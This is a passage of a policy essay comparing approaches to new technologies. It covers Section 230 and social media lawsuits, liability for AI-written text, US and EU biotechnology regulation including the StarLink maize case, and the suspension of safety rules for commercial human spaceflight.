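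The closest thing to an experiment concerns copyright. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Cablevision, a cable company, didn't directly infringe copyright by storing recordings for customers on its own servers. Josh Lerner's *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011) compares investment in American cloud companies before and after the ruling with investment in Europe, where the ruling had no force. It estimates that the ruling added between $728 million and about $1.3 billion to American investment over two and a half years. The comparison removes trends that both regions shared, though the financial crisis of 2008 may have affected them differently. Investors do seem to respond to the risk of liability, but the study doesn't show how strongly they responded to Section 230, which covers different claims and took effect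 when the industry was tiny.

In *Economic Value of Internet Intermediaries and the Role of Liability Protections* (2017), Christian Dippon estimated that weakening both Section 230 and the copyright protections would eliminate about 425,000 U.S. jobs and reduce annual output by about $44 billion. An industry group, the Internet Association, commissioned the study. The figures come from a model of a possible change in the law, so they depend on its assumptions about how companies would respond.

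The benefit is easiest to see for small hosts, because defending a lawsuit costs money even when the host wins. In *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, Doctorow (2026) argues that small, well-run communities are especially vulnerable to legal threats. A volunteer who runs a forum might close it after one letter from a lawyer, whereas Meta can afford to fight. But Section 230 never made such cases free. In *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, David Ardia (2010) studied 184 court decisions and found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defence and that courts took nearly a year on average to decide.

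### Harm, and what stayed hidden

Two well-designed studies have measured some of the harm from social media. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) examined Facebook's staged rollout to American colleges from 2004, comparing changes in students' mental health when it arrived with trends at colleges that didn't yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small average effect across a very large number of people. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) reported a randomised experiment in which some Facebook users were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which raised their self-reported well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

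These are effects of Facebook, and Section 230 is responsible only for the part that lawsuits would have prevented. European teenagers used the same apps under a stricter rule about illegal posts, but that rule didn't cover endless feeds. A notice rule in the United States would probably have done little about those feeds.

The case against immunity is stronger where a company knew about a specific harm and could have stopped it cheaply. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, which by Herrick's account led more than a thousand strangers to come to his home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick said that about 100 complaints to Grindr achieved nothing. Federal courts dismissed his suit, *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), largely under Section 230. Victims of fraud face the same obstacle. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*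 (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a claim over advertisements in which scammers impersonated financial professionals, because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Meta helped create the ads.

Dismissal also limits what the public learns. An American lawsuit normally reaches a stage called discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. If a court dismisses the claim first, the company's internal research and complaint records usually stay private. A whistleblower, Frances Haugen, rather than a trial, brought the best-known internal findings about Instagram and teenage girls to the public in 2021. News From The States quotes the attorney general of Washington, D.C., as saying that Meta's "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful". Meta has not admitted wrongdoing. If he is right, for years the company had evidence that regulators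 and parents needed and few plaintiffs could obtain.

Liability can also suppress information, because a company that expects to hand its research to plaintiffs has a reason not to do the research. An information duty partly avoids this problem by requiring companies to study and report certain harms whether or not anyone sues.

### Legislatures narrow the protection

Congress made its first large exception to Section 230 in 2018, with a law known as FOSTA. The exception lets trafficking victims bring certain federal civil claims against websites and lets states prosecute conduct that would violate federal sex-trafficking law. FOSTA also created a federal crime of running a website to promote prostitution. The main target was Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex. But federal authorities seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA. They used criminal laws that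 Section 230 had never stopped them from enforcing.

The US Government Accountability Office (2021), in *Sex Trafficking*, found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once by March 2021, and that the market had moved towards sites based abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence. Craigslist closed its personal ads, a lawful service, within days of Congress passing the bill. Because the exception covered a whole subject, a cautious company could comply by no longer hosting anything on that subject.

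The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the protection for hosts that don't know about illegal content, but added duties that apply before any harm occurs. Hosts must run a complaints system and explain their removals. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million on X, in December 2025, partly because X had obstructed researchers. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

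The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress adopted this notice rule for one kind of content 28 years after Zeran lost his case. A victim can't sue a platform under the Act for ignoring a request, because only the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces that duty.

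| Rule | What a host must do before any complaint | What it must do after one | Who can act against the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 after Zeran | Nothing | Nothing, outside the exceptions | Mainly federal prosecutors |
| E-Commerce Directive | Nothing general | Remove illegal content quickly or lose protection | The victim, under national law |
| Digital Services Act | Run a complaints system; the largest platforms also assess risks and undergo audits | The same, and explain removals | Regulators, and the victim under national law |
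| Take It Down Act | Set up a process for removal requests | Remove intimate images within 48 hours | The FTC |

### The social media design trials

American plaintiffs eventually found a way around Section 230 by suing over the design of a product instead of the posts on it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys killed in a crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged speeding. The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit because Snap had made the filter itself. Plaintiffs in thousands of later suits have applied the same reasoning to autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications, which they say addicted children.

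The first of these suits to reach a jury ended in March 2026 in Los Angeles. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who had used the platforms since childhood. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta had argued to the trial court that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves. The argument is serious because infinite scroll holds attention only if there is content to scroll through, so an appeal court will have to decide whether design and content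 can be separated.

As of early November, K.G.M.'s verdict was still the only one in the Los Angeles test cases. Plaintiffs in the next two test cases either settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with every defendant, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. A second Los Angeles trial got as far as jury selection. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, then did the same in early November.

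Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 suits continue in federal court. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 bars some claims about particular features, and called it "a fairly significant limitation". Meta sought an immediate appeal over the claims she allowed to proceed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear the appeal because Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A platform can still win under the statute, but it may have to go through a trial first.

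That ruling matters most to defendants with little money. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026), Mike Masnick argues that Section 230's main value was ending bad cases early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects services to delete lawful posts to avoid legal costs. Both are committed defenders of Section 230, but their point about costs is sound. Slower dismissals burden small forums, but they also give plaintiffs a better chance of reaching discovery.

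The largest change came from state governments. In August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists the terms. Teenagers will generally have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will have access to company data and staff and report to a committee of attorneys general. Most of the duties last ten years. The judge approved the agreement on 26 August, giving Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

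These are effectively advance rules, and they resemble parts of the Digital Services Act. But lawyers negotiated them after the alleged harm, no legislature voted on them, and they bind only Meta. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections. If they do, Meta would presumably lose fewer teenagers to them.

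Removing an immunity doesn't make courts fast. New Mexico's case against Meta was slow even though it concerned the company's own promises and not its users' posts. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the state sued in 2021 over Facebook's claims about users' control of their data. The case grew out of the firm Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in the 2016 election season. The judgment came in October 2026, and Meta says it will appeal.

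### Permissionless innovation and its critics

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2014) turned the American approach of the 1990s into a general principle. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, competition, education and changing social norms. His main worry is that if policy is based on the worst imaginable outcome, many of the best outcomes will never happen, and nobody will notice their absence. He accepts precaution where harm is highly probable, immediate and irreversible or catastrophic.

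Thierer's principle relies on remedies after harm occurs, so it fits poorly with immunity from lawsuits, which are one of those remedies. Yet he counts Section 230, which grants that immunity, among the policies that made the internet succeed. Someone could accept his default against advance regulation and still reject the Zeran ruling.

Critics reply that problems become harder to correct once a few platforms dominate, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. People stay on a network because their friends are there, and a business that sells its users' attention will resist rules that reduce it. Penalties large enough to destroy a new company may also have little effect on an established one. By Schuettler's figures, Meta's revenue last year was more than $200 billion, so even the maximum settlement with the states, spread over ten years, would be less than 1% of its revenue each year. Meta's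 shares rose 2% after the New Mexico judgment.

The settlement also counts against the strongest version of this reply. Meta agreed to change its main products within six months, so the features were not hard to reverse. But reaching the agreement took years, and teenagers can't get back the time they spent on the apps during that period.

The dominance of large platforms can also be a reason to keep the immunity. Doctorow argues that repeal would entrench Facebook, since its smaller rivals couldn't afford the lawsuits. In 2021, Mark Zuckerberg proposed that Congress make the protection conditional on having systems to find unlawful content, which Facebook already had. A narrower rule could avoid much of this entrenchment by making hosts liable only when they ignore a specific complaint, or by requiring more of the largest platforms, as the EU does.

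### Text that an AI system writes

Section 230 protects an online service from liability only for information that someone else provided. The statute defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. If a chatbot writes a false accusation, the company behind it seems at least partly responsible for creating that accusation. In *Large Libel Models?*, Eugene Volokh (2023) concludes that the statute doesn't protect AI companies in such a case. Section 230's two original sponsors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have taken the same view.

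The opposing argument, which the lawyer Jess Miers made on Techdirt in 2023, is that a model's output comes from its training data and the user's prompt, both of which other people supply. Courts have protected search engines that automatically write short summaries of web pages, and the statute expressly covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond those activities. The Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

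Volokh's reading fits the statute better for text that a model composes. When a chatbot told the man in the pension example to put everything into one fund, no other person had provided that advice. His reading fits less clearly when a system quotes or closely summarises a web page, since the harmful statement may then be somebody else's. Many products mix composed and quoted text in a single reply, so a court might have to examine the reply sentence by sentence.

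Companies haven't always relied on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court used ordinary defamation law instead to reject a radio host's claim over a false accusation by ChatGPT. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed explicitly excluding generative AI from Section 230's protection. Such a law would leave AI companies under ordinary liability without requiring licences or tests. Section 230 kept the United States from trying that policy for user posts.

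## Biotechnology under existing law

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. This technique, recombinant DNA, alarmed some of its developers, and governments had to decide whether it needed its own laws. The United States put strict conditions on the early experiments and relaxed them as evidence came in, but Congress never passed a general statute on genetic engineering. Agencies reviewed the products under older laws, and people could still sue over harm. Biotechnology companies therefore had much less legal protection than Section 230 gave websites.

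### From a research pause to the NIH guidelines

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The committee had little data on the danger, so it also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to test the hazards and write guidelines.

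Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the press, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. Participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead under conditions that minimized the risk. Nearly everyone accepted that each experiment needed both physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, meaning organisms that can't survive outside the laboratory. Some participants spent their free time at the conference planning how to build such organisms.

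The organisers had mostly invited people who were doing this research or considering it, so the voters had an interest in ending the pause. The rules that followed were still strict. In June 1976 the NIH banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities of the kind used for the deadliest germs. These guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so private companies had no legal duty to follow them. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none.

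Meanwhile, researchers worked to reduce the risks and test them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, bred a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that died without nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe led a test of a danger that Berg's committee had named. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Their team reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. A test of one virus in one host couldn't show that every combination of genes was safe, but by then laboratories had also done many experiments without any known outbreak.

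The NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps from the late 1970s. By 1986, only a very small category of experiments, including releases into the environment, still needed individual approval from its director.

### The Coordinated Framework

By the early 1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered products and test engineered organisms outdoors. The Reagan administration formed a working group in 1984 and published its policy in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). The group concluded that existing laws were adequate "for the most part". Certain microbes needed extra requirements, which agencies could impose under statutes they already had.

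The group said it did not seek a new statute because existing laws could protect people sooner and gave the industry more certainty. A single law would also have had to cover products as different as vaccines, pesticides and food, which separate agencies already regulated.

The framework also favoured regulating products over processes. Under a product-based system, regulators look at what a plant contains and how people will use it, whereas under a process-based system they decide whether to review a plant based on how it was made. Supporters of the product approach argue that two plants with the same DNA carry the same risk, however breeders made them. The best argument for the process approach is that regulators need some way to choose which plants to examine, and a new technique is an easy sign that experience may be lacking.

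The decision not to pass a new law left considerable advance regulation in place. The table summarizes in simplified form how that regulation worked for the main products, including rules that agencies added after 1986.

| Agency | Product | Before release or sale |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drugs | Approval, after clinical trials |
| FDA | Foods from engineered plants | Usually no approval; voluntary consultation |
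| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Pesticides, including those a plant makes itself | Registration, with conditions on use |
| EPA | Some new industrial microbes | Notice before manufacture |
| Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Plants that might be pests | Permit or notification, until the developer shows there is no pest risk |

The government held back from regulating biotechnology only in that Congress added no new statute. Officials wrote in 1986 that companies would have to demonstrate safety to an agency before selling an agricultural or industrial product.

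The USDA didn't follow the product principle closely. Its 1987 rules treated an engineered plant as a possible pest if the developer had used a plant pest to make it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). At first this covered most engineered plants, because the usual method relied on material from plant pests. Newer methods didn't, so plants made with them could avoid review altogether. In 2016 the USDA told a Penn State scientist that the rules didn't cover a mushroom he had edited to brown more slowly. The mushroom was probably harmless, but it avoided review because of how he had made it.

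### The FDA's policy on food

In its *Statement of Policy: Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties* (1992), the FDA applied the product principle more consistently by treating food from an engineered plant like any other food. American law doesn't require approval before someone sells a new kind of potato, but the seller is responsible for its safety and the FDA can act against harmful food. A developer needed approval beforehand only if it added a substance that differed significantly from those already in food.

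The FDA listed what developers should check, such as whether the plant made more of its natural toxins, had lost nutrients or had gained an allergen. If a gene came from a food that commonly causes allergies, developers were to assume the new food would cause them too unless they could show otherwise. Labels had to mention a material change in the food, but not the use of genetic engineering. The FDA also invited developers to consult it before selling a product, and they have routinely done so, partly because food companies and foreign buyers want reassurance.

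The seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a gene from Brazil nuts to soybeans to make animal feed more nutritious. In *Identification of a Brazil-Nut Allergen in Transgenic Soybeans* (1996), Julie Nordlee and colleagues tested the beans against blood from nine people with Brazil nut allergies, and eight samples reacted. Pioneer dropped the product before selling any. This was an easy case because the gene came from a known allergen and the researchers could find people who were already allergic to it, which they could not do for a protein that nobody has eaten before.

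The policy's weak point is that the developer decides whether its own food is different enough to need approval. In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. This would have turned the voluntary consultation into a duty to provide information, but the FDA never finalized the rule.

### Europe's approval system

The European Community chose a process-based system in 1990. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically modified organism (GMO) needed consent first, whatever the change to its genes. The law exempted plants altered with radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations, because breeders had used those methods for decades.

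The EU stopped approving new GMOs in October 1998. No law suspended approvals, but in June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block new ones until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GMOs. Public trust in food regulators was low after the British government admitted in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The EU met the governments' condition by adopting labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and approvals resumed in May 2004, although several countries kept national bans afterwards.

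The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization over its halt on approving engineered crops. A panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay, without deciding whether the crops were safe. European farmers still grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. But the EU imports large amounts of engineered soya to feed livestock, which suggests that European governments limit cultivation because of concerns about farming and what voters will accept, rather than because they think the crops are unsafe to eat.

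### Health, weeds and the cost of approval

*Genetically Engineered Crops: Experiences and Prospects* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2016), the most thorough review of the results, examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than other foods. It also compared long-term trends in diseases such as cancer in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where they mostly hadn't. It found no pattern suggesting that the crops had caused disease. Comparing whole countries would probably reveal a large effect, though it could miss a small one.

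These results come from crops that companies had tested and agencies had usually reviewed. They are good evidence that the American system was strict enough for those crops, but they can't show that the reviews were unnecessary.

The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had damaged the environment, but it called the evolution of resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Many farmers had planted crops that tolerate the herbicide glyphosate and sprayed little else, which allowed resistant weeds to spread.

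Insect-resistant crops raised a similar problem, but the EPA acted in advance. These crops make a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that kills certain insects. The EPA required growers to plant some ordinary crop nearby as a refuge, where insects without resistance could survive and breed with any resistant ones. The committee found that resistance developed slowly where the plants produced enough of the toxin and farmers kept refuges. Growers of glyphosate-tolerant crops had no comparable duty. Weeds and insects differ biologically, and some insects became resistant anyway, so the comparison isn't a clean test. Lawsuits could hardly have replaced such a duty, because resistant weeds result from thousands of farmers' spraying decisions and a neighbour has no particular person to sue.

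Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford (2007) estimated in *Compliance costs for regulatory approval of new biotech crops* that a company spent about $6 million to $15 million on regulatory compliance for a new type of engineered maize. The consultancy Phillips McDougall (2011) surveyed large developers for an industry association and reported a higher figure, about $35 million out of a total development cost of $136 million. Both estimates include the cost of satisfying foreign regulators, so American rules account for only part of them.

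Approval costs matter most for minor crops. American farmers plant roughly 90 million acres of maize and 300,000 acres of lettuce. Spread over one year's planting, a $10 million approval costs about 11 cents an acre for maize and $33 for lettuce. Companies have concentrated on maize, soya, cotton and oilseed rape, and after a series of mergers four firms dominate the business. Regulation is only part of the explanation, because patents, research costs and consumers' dislike of engineered food also favoured large companies and major crops. Public researchers still brought one minor crop, a virus-resistant papaya, to market in Hawaii in 1998.

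Argentina exempts many gene-edited plants from its rules for GMOs, which makes approval cheaper. Agustina Whelan, Patricia Gutti and Martin Lema (2020), in *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*, found that smaller companies and public institutes accounted for much more of the activity in gene editing than they had in older GMOs. This is only weak evidence that cheaper approval brings in smaller developers, because gene editing is also a cheaper technique and would have attracted them anyway.

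### StarLink maize

The best-known failure began with an advance rule for StarLink, a Bt maize from Aventis CropScience. Its protein, Cry9C, survived heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestion, as many food allergens do. The EPA couldn't rule out allergies, so in 1998 it registered StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use. Aventis was responsible for making sure growers kept the maize separate.

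The restriction was a poor fit with how Americans grow and handle grain. Maize pollen travels on the wind, and local grain stores mix deliveries from many farms. Some growers said nobody had told them about the restriction. StarLink covered less than 0.5% of American maize land in 2000, but nobody routinely checked the food supply for it.

A coalition of environmental and consumer groups had a private laboratory test maize products from supermarkets, and in September 2000 the coalition announced that Taco Bell taco shells contained StarLink DNA. Kraft, which sold the shells, recalled them within days. Aventis gave up its StarLink registration that October, and recalls eventually covered about 300 products.

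The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2001) investigated reports from people who thought they had reacted to the maize. It found 28 people whose symptoms fitted an allergic reaction and tested blood from 17 of them. None had antibodies to Cry9C. Scientists advising the EPA thought the test was too limited to rule out an allergy, but nobody has confirmed a case.

The financial damage was much clearer. Aventis and other companies agreed to pay $110 million to farmers who had not grown StarLink, and food companies settled a consumer suit for $9 million. The USDA also spent millions of dollars buying contaminated seed. *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (Carter and Smith 2007) found that the contamination lowered American maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year. The 2000 crop was worth about $18 billion, so a fall of that size would have cost growers more than $1 billion,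 roughly ten times their settlement. Much of this was a transfer to buyers, who paid lower prices, and not a loss to the country. Even so, liability made Aventis pay for only part of the harm to farmers, although the company could pay and its product was easy to identify.

The EPA decided afterwards not to approve maize for animal feed alone, since it couldn't count on anyone to keep feed and food separate. A restriction on use does little if the regulator can't check compliance. The response after StarLink was found in food went fairly well, mainly because a laboratory could detect its DNA in a taco shell.

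### Revising the rules

Contamination continued in 2006, when traces of LibertyLink, an unapproved experimental rice, turned up in the American rice supply. Bayer, which had by then bought Aventis CropScience, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. The USDA published a list of lessons in 2007, and Congress told it to act on them in 2008.

The USDA started revising its rules in 2004. It proposed a new rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another in 2017 and withdrew it within the year. In 2020 it adopted a rule that exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, as well as plants whose combination of species, trait and biological mechanism the agency had already judged safe.

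Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck the rule down in December 2024 because the USDA had explained two decisions badly. The department had argued for years that it should use its powers over weeds to regulate engineered plants, but in 2020 it declined to do so without addressing its earlier arguments. It had also justified the conventional-breeding exemption with a 1989 scientific report that described the risks of ordinary breeding as manageable. The department didn't mention that a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had rejected the assumption that those risks are always acceptable.

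Donato allowed the reasoning behind the other exemption, because there the USDA had acknowledged the contrary evidence and relied on 30 years of its own reviews. He also said the department might be able to justify the conventional-breeding exemption with a proper explanation. An agency can therefore relax its rules based on experience, but it must openly address the evidence against doing so. The ruling applied only from that day. At least 99 plants had already received exemptions, and Donato thought undoing past releases would invite chaos.

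The old rules returned, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the USDA expected to publish an interim replacement during the year. In May the department asked for public comment in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). It wrote that decades of reviews had found no distinct set of pest risks from engineered plants, and asked whether it should keep distinguishing them from conventional ones. None of the department's questions specifically concerns weeds, one of the two points on which it lost in court. In November it was still handling petitions to release individual plants from regulation, including one for a new maize (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

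The EU has moved towards the product approach, also slowly. In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer mutation techniques, such as gene editing, fell under the GMO rules. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full approval, while a plant with many random changes from radiation didn't. The European Parliament and Council responded with the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

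The Regulation creates two categories for plants that contain no genes from species they couldn't breed with.

- Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. Once an authority has verified this, the plant is exempt from GMO law. Ordinary food, seed and environmental liability law still applies.
- Category 2 covers the rest, which still need approval, though the safety data required can vary with the risk.

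Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. Lawmakers explained that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a good reason to regulate the trait, but the Regulation does not apply to conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops, so whether a plant is regulated still depends partly on how it was bred.

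Campaigners object that shoppers won't be able to avoid the new plants. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), Luigi Tozzi of Safe Food Advocacy Europe calls them "invisible and undetectable" and says they have no labelling or traceability requirements. He is right about food labels, but sellers must label category 1 seed, and a public database will list each plant. Detection is a more serious problem because laboratories can't always distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one. A group that tested supermarket food, as campaigners did with StarLink, might find nothing. Keeping insecticidal plants out of category 1 reduces the harm that undetected plants could do.

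### Why relaxation was reasonable

The NIH could safely relax its guidelines because researchers could keep the early experiments contained. Work moved from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to small field trials and finally to sale, and a failure at one stage could stop a product before many people encountered it. Scientists could also test some of the main fears cheaply, as they did with the polyoma virus and the Brazil nut soybean. In terms of Gans's model, they could learn from laboratory tests before adoption. Such containment protects against accidents, but much less against deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help make biological weapons.

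Releases of engineered crops were only partly reversible. Kraft could take taco shells off the shelves, but engineered plants that escape can keep reproducing. In 2003, seed and pollen escaped from trials of a glyphosate-tolerant grass in Oregon. The developer, Scotts, paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007 and spent years trying to remove the grass, which still grows wild in the area. Most engineered crops, including maize and soya, are easier to withdraw because they rarely survive without farmers.

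The FDA, EPA and USDA were also able to regulate biotechnology because they already had scientists, budgets and the power to keep at least some products off the market. It was plausible to claim in 1986 that existing law was enough because that law included those powers. Someone who makes the same claim about an AI product needs to name the agency that could examine it and stop its sale.

Finally, the NIH could change its guidelines because they were conditions on grants and an expert committee could recommend changes as results arrived. It revised them repeatedly within ten years of issuing them, whereas the USDA has spent 22 years trying to replace a regulation from 1987.

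## Private spaceflight and a ban on early safety rules

In 2004 SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane, became the first commercial craft to carry a person into space. That December the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act gave the US government power to regulate the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft, but suspended most of that power for eight years. Congress wanted the industry to gain experience before anyone wrote detailed rules. The Act is unusual because it wrote the delay into law, with an end date and an exception for accidents. One research group now proposes copying this approach for AI.

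### What the Act banned and what it kept

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees private launches as well as aviation in the United States. A company needs a licence or permit for every commercial launch, whether the rocket carries tourists or satellites. To get a licence, it must show that the flight won't endanger people or property outside the operation. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) describes extra requirements for flights with people on board, such as a crew trained for emergencies and able to put out a cabin fire. These requirements also make passengers safer, but the FAA can impose them because a crew that loses control might hurt people on the ground.

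The ban covers rules meant to protect the people on board. Instead, the company must tell passengers in writing about the known hazards, the craft's safety record and how many people have died in spaceflight. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, it must also warn them, before taking their money, that the government hasn't certified the craft as safe. Passengers must then consent in writing.

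Passengers also give up most of their right to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that the FAA must require companies and passengers to sign waivers releasing their claims against each other. If a passenger died, the family would probably recover little unless the company had been grossly negligent, according to *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023), a RAND study by Ligor, Miller and colleagues.

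People on the ground can still claim damages from the company, which must show that it can pay them, typically by buying insurance. SpaceNews reports that the government would pay for damage above the required cover, up to a much higher limit. Together, these arrangements deal with much of the judgment-proof problem.

| | Passengers | People outside the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Advance regulation | Little that is meant for their own safety | The company needs a licence or permit |
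| Warning and consent | Required in writing | None |
| After an accident | They have waived most claims | They can sue, with insurance and government money behind the company |

For passengers, this is closer to immunity than to ordinary forbearance.

### The trigger for earlier rules

The ban has an exception, in 51 U.S.C. 50905(c). The FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice at any time if, during a licensed or permitted commercial human spaceflight, it did one of two things:

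- It caused a serious or fatal injury to someone on board.
- It contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of such an injury.

The FAA must describe the incident when it issues the rule, and the rule can apply only to flights that carry people for payment.

Including near misses was sensible because it lets the FAA act before anyone dies, but the agency still has to wait for a flight to go wrong. If its engineers noticed a dangerous valve in a drawing, they couldn't ban it to protect passengers until it had caused trouble with people on board. In September 2022 Blue Origin lost a New Shepard, the type of rocket that carries its tourists, on a flight without a crew, although the capsule landed safely. Because nobody was on board, the accident apparently didn't allow the FAA to restrict the design for passengers' safety, though it could still use its powers to protect the public.

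### The SpaceShipTwo crash

On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for the tourism company Virgin Galactic, broke up on a test flight over California. It had a movable tail section, called the feather, which pilots raised to slow the craft on its way down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported in *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) that the copilot had unlocked the feather too early, just after the craft passed 0.8 times the speed of sound. The forces on the tail then pushed the feather open, and the craft broke up about 13 seconds after its carrier plane had released it.

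The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, survived after the breakup threw him clear (SpacePolicyOnline, *NTSB*). Nobody on the ground was hurt. The NTSB said the probable cause was Scaled's failure to guard against a single human error destroying the craft.

The crash met the trigger's conditions, since Scaled was flying under an FAA permit, a crew member died, and the design included a lock that one mistaken action could open. No other event has met them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Yet the FAA issued no new rule. The Act didn't require one, and the NTSB hadn't recommended one.

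It is less clear why the FAA held back. SpaceNews reported that Virgin Galactic had already added a device to stop pilots unlocking the feather too soon, so a rule about feathers would have added little. The FAA also seems to have been reluctant to generalise, telling Congress in 2017 that it would be "imprudent" to judge future vehicles by one experimental test programme.

A broader rule might have banned any spacecraft that a single human error could destroy. It would have addressed the cause the NTSB identified, though companies could have argued that it went beyond the feature that failed.

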